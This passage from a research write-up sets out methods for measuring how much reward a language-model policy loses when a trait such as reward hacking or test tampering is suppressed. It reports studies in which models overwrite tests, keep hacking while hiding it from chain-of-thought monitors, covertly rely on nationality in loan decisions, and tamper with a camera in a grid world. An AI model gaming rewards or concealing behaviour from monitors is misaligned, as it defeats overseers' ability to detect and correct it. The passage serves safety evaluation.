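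To judge how quickly the trait returns, the experimenter needs a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the unwanted data. Ideally, the retrained model should not recover the material when it is trained further on something harmless. For a coding policy, the natural control is a policy trained with the loophole closed. The experimenter opens the loophole, trains both policies on the original reward, and compares how soon each starts tampering. If tampering returns after 10 steps in the penalised policy and appears after 90 in the control, the penalised policy had probably kept much of what it needed to tamper.

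The two policies also have to start with similar rates of the trait. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that in unlearning, the gain from retraining is hard to interpret if models start at different accuracies, and it compares versions whose starting accuracies are nearly identical. Starting rates matter at least as much in reinforcement learning. With 256 responses per step, as in the coding study, a policy that tampers in 1% of responses produces two or three examples per step, while one that tampers in 0.01% produces one about every 39 steps. The first policy will relearn tampering sooner even if the two are otherwise alike.

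The length of the delay also depends on the training settings. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how well an image classifier resists the return of forgotten data by the delay before relearning converges, and finds that the choice of step size matters when comparing methods. A delay is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a control trained in the same way.

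This check has a more serious weakness for measuring reward cost. If a policy can hide the trait without losing reward, it gains no reward by showing it openly again when the penalty ends. The detector's score may stay low indefinitely, and the original reward won't rise because it never fell. A policy that has dropped an unnecessary trait may behave in the same way. The check is therefore least useful after a measured reward cost of zero, when an experimenter most needs to know whether the policy has hidden the trait. It works better when the policy has suppressed the trait and lost reward by doing so.

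### When hiding has to cost reward

All four checks look for a hidden trait after the fact. In some cases an experimenter can predict in advance that hiding the trait will reduce reward. If the detector reads the chain of thought, and the model can carry out the behaviour only by writing out the steps, then a policy that stops writing them can no longer carry out the behaviour and loses the reward it earned. If the model can carry out the behaviour without writing the steps, it can leave them out and keep the reward.

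The OpenAI coding model kept hacking after it stopped writing recognisable thoughts about hacking, so it evidently did not need those thoughts, at least in that form. The model that Wong and colleagues trained to program learned to tamper with the tests without any chain of thought. A detector that reads reasoning would not catch a trait that simple.

Models often don't need the reasoning they write. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding it for the final answer alone. They measured how much that answer depended on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at every point and calculating the probability that the model would still give the same answer. If *p*ₖ is this probability after the first *k* of *T* pieces of text, their measure is

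causal importance = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and that probability never changes, the causal importance is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 80% of the reasoning and 0.9 after that, the causal importance is about 0.29 in natural-logarithm units.

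During training, causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 18 it ended below 0.1. In those tasks the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. Causal importance rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A long run on the original reward may make the trait easier to hide, because the model can learn not to rely on its written reasoning even when that reasoning isn't penalised.

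### Testing for dependence on written reasoning

To apply the truncation test to a trait, an experimenter cuts the policy's reasoning short, has it finish its response, and uses ground-truth labels to check whether the response still has the trait. Zhou and Tao ran a similar test on their unpenalised policy, in which nearly every response was a hack. With only the first 30% of its reasoning, the policy gave the same answer as with all of it 94.5% of the time. The remaining 70% had little influence on whether the policy hacked, so it could have changed that text freely without losing reward.

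Truncation is a form of ablation, so it can't show whether the policy could have learned to manage without the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer directly. They split the tasks into two groups based on causal importance and a measure of whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. In tasks where both were low, the models that reasoned ended up 5.3 percentage points less accurate on average than those that answered directly, but in the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate.

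To learn whether hacking depends on written reasoning, an experimenter could train a policy on the flawed reward with a prompt that makes it answer immediately, then compare how often it hacks with a policy that reasons first. This comparison measures the reward cost of removing written reasoning, and hiding is not a concern because the prompt leaves no room for reasoning. If the two hack equally often, a policy can leave out its reasoning without losing reward. If the direct-answer policy never learns to hack despite enough training, the hack probably requires written reasoning, and a policy that leaves it out will lose reward. A policy could still write its reasoning in a form that the detector misses.

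Truncating the reasoning also removes information, which makes the result harder to interpret. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to several common tests, which cut the reasoning short, insert errors into it, or replace it with meaningless filler of the same length. In each case the answer may change because the text now contains less information, or wrong information, rather than because the model was following the steps. The paper's alternative test keeps every step but shuffles the order. If the original answer becomes much less probable, the model was relying on how the steps followed from one another.

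The shuffling test can wrongly suggest that a model does not need a list of independent facts, because the list may be essential to the answer but work in any order. *CRoS* calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before training, which suits its purpose of rewarding good reasoning. An experimenter who wants to know what a finished policy depends on should calculate them with that policy instead.

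Developers can also make a model more dependent on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 64 examples of expert reasoning for each of eight tasks in which causal importance had been close to zero. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised it, without reducing accuracy. Making the model more dependent on its reasoning before both the penalised and the unpenalised run could increase the reward it loses by hiding the trait.

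Even when a model's answer depends on its reasoning, the reasoning may not mention the trait. *CRoS* tested this by adding hints to problems and looking at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Models trained with the shuffling reward acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. Even the better models therefore left the hint out of their reasoning about two thirds of the time.

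## Turning the results into bounds on the cost

When the checks leave some doubt about whether a trait is gone, a range is a more honest result than a single figure for the reward cost. Let *B* be the best original reward reached in any run, *P* the original reward of the penalised policy, and *F* the original reward of a policy that has passed the checks for the trait. Then

*B* − *P* ≤ *c* ≤ *B* − *F*

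The upper bound holds if *B* is the best attainable reward, because the best trait-free policy earns at least as much as any other trait-free policy. The lower bound holds if the penalised run finished learning and false positives did not lower its reward.

In the test-editing example, the best agent earns 0.90 and the penalised agent, which hides its edits, earns 0.88. Suppose the experimenter also trains an agent that passes every check and earns 0.77. The reward cost of editing then lies between 0.02 and 0.13, which includes the true value of 0.10. Because the lower bound is above zero, the experimenter can conclude that the objective requires the edits, but can't yet tell whether a ban would lower the pass rate by 2 points or by 13. Training a trait-free agent that earns more would reduce the upper bound. The lower bound would rise if a better detector forced the penalised agent to give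 up more reward to hide its edits.

If the penalised policy passes the checks, it can serve as the trait-free policy. Its loss of reward is then an upper bound on the cost, because another trait-free policy may earn more reward.

Sometimes the two bounds contradict each other. If false positives lower the penalised agent's reward to 0.74, the lower bound is 0.16 but the upper bound is 0.13. An honest agent can earn 0.77, so the penalised agent did worse than the best honest agent, and the lower bound from its run is invalid. The experimenter should report a cost between 0 and 0.13 and look for the fault in the penalised run.

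### Errors in the bounds

If *B* falls short of the best attainable reward, both ends of the interval are too low by the same amount. The lower end is still valid, though looser, but the upper end may drop below the true cost. For example, if the unpenalised agent reaches only 0.86 and the penalised one 0.85, the interval becomes 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes the true cost of 0.10. When the reward has a known maximum, the experimenter can use it in place of *B* to calculate the upper end. An agent can pass at most 100% of its tasks, so the cost can't exceed 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, regardless of how well the unpenalised agent did.

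*B* should be the highest reward from any run, including the penalised ones. If the unpenalised agent earns 0.85 and the penalised one 0.88, the simple difference is −0.03, but setting *B* to 0.88 gives an interval of 0 to 0.11. Choosing the best of many runs can overstate *B*, because that run may have scored well on the evaluation tasks by chance. Overstating *B* raises both ends of the interval and can make the lower bound invalid. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the run on one set of tasks and score it on another.

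Chance affects the other rewards too. Suppose each of the three agents attempts its own set of 500 tasks. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence on each side widens the interval from 0.02–0.13 to 0–0.17, so we can no longer conclude that the objective requires the edits. With 5,000 tasks per agent, the interval is 0.01–0.14.

The evidence that a policy is trait-free also comes from a limited sample. If 128 responses contain no edits, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. An edit can earn at most one point, so an agent that submitted nothing in those cases would lose at most another 0.023 on average. This raises the upper bound from 0.13 to about 0.15. With 3,000 edit-free responses, the correction is only 0.001.

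The checks and the reward must also come from the same checkpoint. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding runs in which the model first tried to hack and failed, then returned to solving problems legitimately, and later hacked successfully. An experimenter who checked the model in the middle phase but took *F* from the end of the run would mistake a hacking policy's reward for an honest policy's, and the upper bound would be too low.

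### Trait-free policies without a detector

An upper bound needs a policy without the trait, and the trait's apparent absence is easier to trust if training didn't reward hiding it. The most direct method is to train in an environment where the trait earns no reward, as Wong and colleagues did when they closed the loophole for their baseline runs. No detector affects the reward, so training doesn't reward disguising the trait. Showing the trait doesn't lower the reward either, so a policy that started with it may keep it. The experimenter therefore has to run the checks with the loophole open and score the policy on the original reward.

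This method works only for a loophole that the experimenter knows about and can close without changing the rest of the task. If the only way to protect the tests is to stop the agent from writing any files, the agent may fail to learn useful skills. Its reward would then be low for reasons unrelated to tampering, so the upper bound would be loose.

#### Myopic optimisation with approval

A second method is useful when the trait pays off only over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents at Google DeepMind with what they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if it leads to high reward later. With MONA, only two things count:

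training signal for an action = its immediate reward + an overseer's approval of it

The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as helpful.

In one task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were too easy, because easy tests raised its reward in the second step. Under MONA, which used the same feedback, the second step had no influence on how the agent learned to write tests. Across ten seeds, MONA agents earned less of the observed reward but did better on high-quality held-out tests. Unusually, the model was prompted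 to program badly so that training had something to improve.

The reward cost in the same study's loan task is known by construction. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. It received +1 for matching the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The applicant's nationality matched the label every time, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that uses nationality can therefore average 1, and one that doesn't can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the reward cost of not using nationality is 0.6.

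A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinarily trained agents earned more than 0.4, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Subtracting their reward from the maximum of 1 would give a measured cost below 0.6. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same label. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, so their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents' reward hardly changed. They earned about 0.4 on the original applications, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6, almost exactly the true cost.

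The reward in the MONA runs also included the monitor, so a missing detector does not explain the difference. An agent gains from hiding nationality in the summary only if the reward for its later decision also counts towards the summary, and MONA removes that connection. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove more generally that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

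The overseer must not base its approval on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen model decide from the summary. Nationality then began to affect decisions again, because the agent could earn approval by helping the frozen model use it.

MONA also has no effect on single-step hacks. Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests and submitted its program in a single response, so MONA would not have discouraged this. MONA does not guarantee that a multi-step trait disappears either, because a policy may have had the trait before training, or the first step towards it may earn approval for other reasons. Policies trained with MONA therefore need the same checks as any others.

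The method can also reduce performance, because it discourages excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand as well as harmful ones. An example is the move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a blunder to top players. *B* − *F* may therefore include reward lost by giving up harmless strategies. In theory this loss can be zero, since Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval exactly reflects the future reward under an optimal policy. But an experimenter would need approval based on the best trait-free policy, which is usually what they are trying to find.

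*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) shows how loose the bound can become. In this small grid world, an agent earns one point for pushing a box into a hole, but it can earn a second by tampering with a camera and pushing in another box. In the original study's released results, ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of episodes. MONA with ideal approval led to none, and the agent did the intended task in 99.9% of them. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent still never tampered, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

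Ignoring a small per-step penalty, tampering earns 2 points and the intended behaviour earns 1, so the true cost is about 1. The policy trained with ideal approval gives an upper bound close to that. The one trained with learned approval earns about 0.12, so it gives a valid but nearly useless upper bound of about 1.9. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to tamper, so passing the check shows little about what the training method achieved. These runs were pilots of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most used a single seed. Longer training might have produced a competent honest agent, or brought the tampering back.

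#### Regularisation on the prompt

A third method, the KL penalty on the prompt from *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, requires neither a detector nor an overseer. It kept hacking below 3% without lowering accuracy.

The method is based on the idea that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task. Two further experiments support this. Adjusting the model's activations while it processed the prompt gave better combinations of hacking rate and accuracy than adjusting them during the response. Copying prompt activations from one model into another could also transfer or reduce hacking.

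The penalty never scores the response, so the policy gains nothing by disguising a hack. But because the penalty doesn't measure the trait itself, a policy could learn to hack without changing how it processes the prompt, and the checks would have to catch this. A hacking rate of up to 3% also requires the correction for the remaining trait, which would add up to 0.03 to an upper bound if each task is worth one point.

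Accuracy doesn't count the reward that hacks earned. A related method shows how much reward a policy can lose while its accuracy holds. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole like the one Wong and colleagues used. They put the same system prompt before each problem during training, and used a KL penalty to keep the model's responses without that prompt close to the original model's. They also tried an ordinary KL penalty on the responses with the prompt.

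The table shows the results under the training prompt. Correct programs and hacks both pass the flawed tests, so each earns one point under the original reward. The upper bound compares each policy with the one trained without regularisation and ignores sampling error.

| Training | Correct programs | Hacks | Original reward | Upper bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 45.4% | 49.8% | 0.95 | – |
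| KL without the training prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary KL | 40.7% | 0% | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The first penalty lowered accuracy by only about a point, but the original reward fell by more than half. Ordinary KL regularisation also eliminated the hacks, but the model learned less programming, so it gives a looser upper bound. Before training, the model solved 38.0% of the problems. These bounds are tentative because the results vary a lot between runs and the hacking label covers only one kind of hack.

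An ordinary KL penalty can also prevent improvements that training would otherwise make. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training alone was reducing hacks, but a stronger KL penalty removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The choice of which text the KL penalty covers also matters. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported that models trained on very hard coding problems with known loopholes still learned to hack under a KL penalty on the whole response, but their reasoning reflected the hacking less often than in runs without the penalty. The result held in three seeds with one model, and a second model showed the same pattern. The penalty acts like a small reward for reasoning that resembles the original model's, and the original model seldom reasoned about hacking. Limiting the penalty to the final code roughly halved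 the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour. An experimenter can therefore make a trait harder to see even without training against a detector.

### Verdicts for each combination of findings

The table below assumes that the unpenalised policy has the trait. Reward has "held" if the penalised policy's original reward is within measurement error of the unpenalised policy's. The independent check is one of those described in the previous section, preferably ground-truth outcomes.

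| Original reward | Detector score | Independent check | Permitted conclusion | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Fell | No trait found | The cost is probably close to zero. | Repeat with more seeds and a larger sample of responses. |
| Held | Fell | Trait found | The policy hid the trait, and its cost is unknown. | Train a policy without a detector to get an upper bound. |
| Held | Did not fall | Trait found | The penalty did not work, and the cost is unknown. | Test the detector on stored examples, then raise the penalty. |
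| Held | Did not fall | No trait found | The cost is close to zero if the check is right. The detector may be flagging innocent responses. | Label a sample of flagged responses by hand. |
| Fell | Fell | No trait found | The cost is at most the measured loss. | Train for longer, and run a control with random penalties. |
| Fell | Fell | Trait found | The loss is a lower bound if learning finished and false positives did no harm. | Test those two conditions, then find a trait-free policy. |
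| Fell | Did not fall | Trait found | The penalty disrupted training, and the loss gives no reliable bound. | Run a control with random penalties, then try other penalty sizes. |
| Fell | Did not fall | No trait found | The loss is an upper bound, perhaps inflated by false positives. | Correct the detector's threshold and repeat the run. |

In the loan task, ordinary agents would fall in the second row if their reward matched that of agents trained without the monitor. Each seed has to be classified separately, because seeds of the same experiment can fall in different rows, as they did for Zhou and Tao.

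An upper bound close to zero is the strongest evidence that a developer can do without the trait. If the interval runs from zero to a large number, the experiment is inconclusive, even if the penalised run lost no reward.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge such a test:

- how the experimenters defined the trait, how they labelled it, and how often the labels were wrong
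- the original reward and its scale, the starting model, the length of training and any regularisation
- what the detector scored, its true and false positive rates at the start and end of training, and the size and form of the penalty
- any other pressure on the model's reasoning, including KL penalties, limits on length and accidental grading
- the original reward and the labelled rate of the trait for every seed, with and without the penalty, measured at the same checkpoint
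- which independent checks they ran, on how many responses, and whether they used any of those checks to choose settings
- where the best reward and the trait-free policy came from, and the resulting interval with its sampling error
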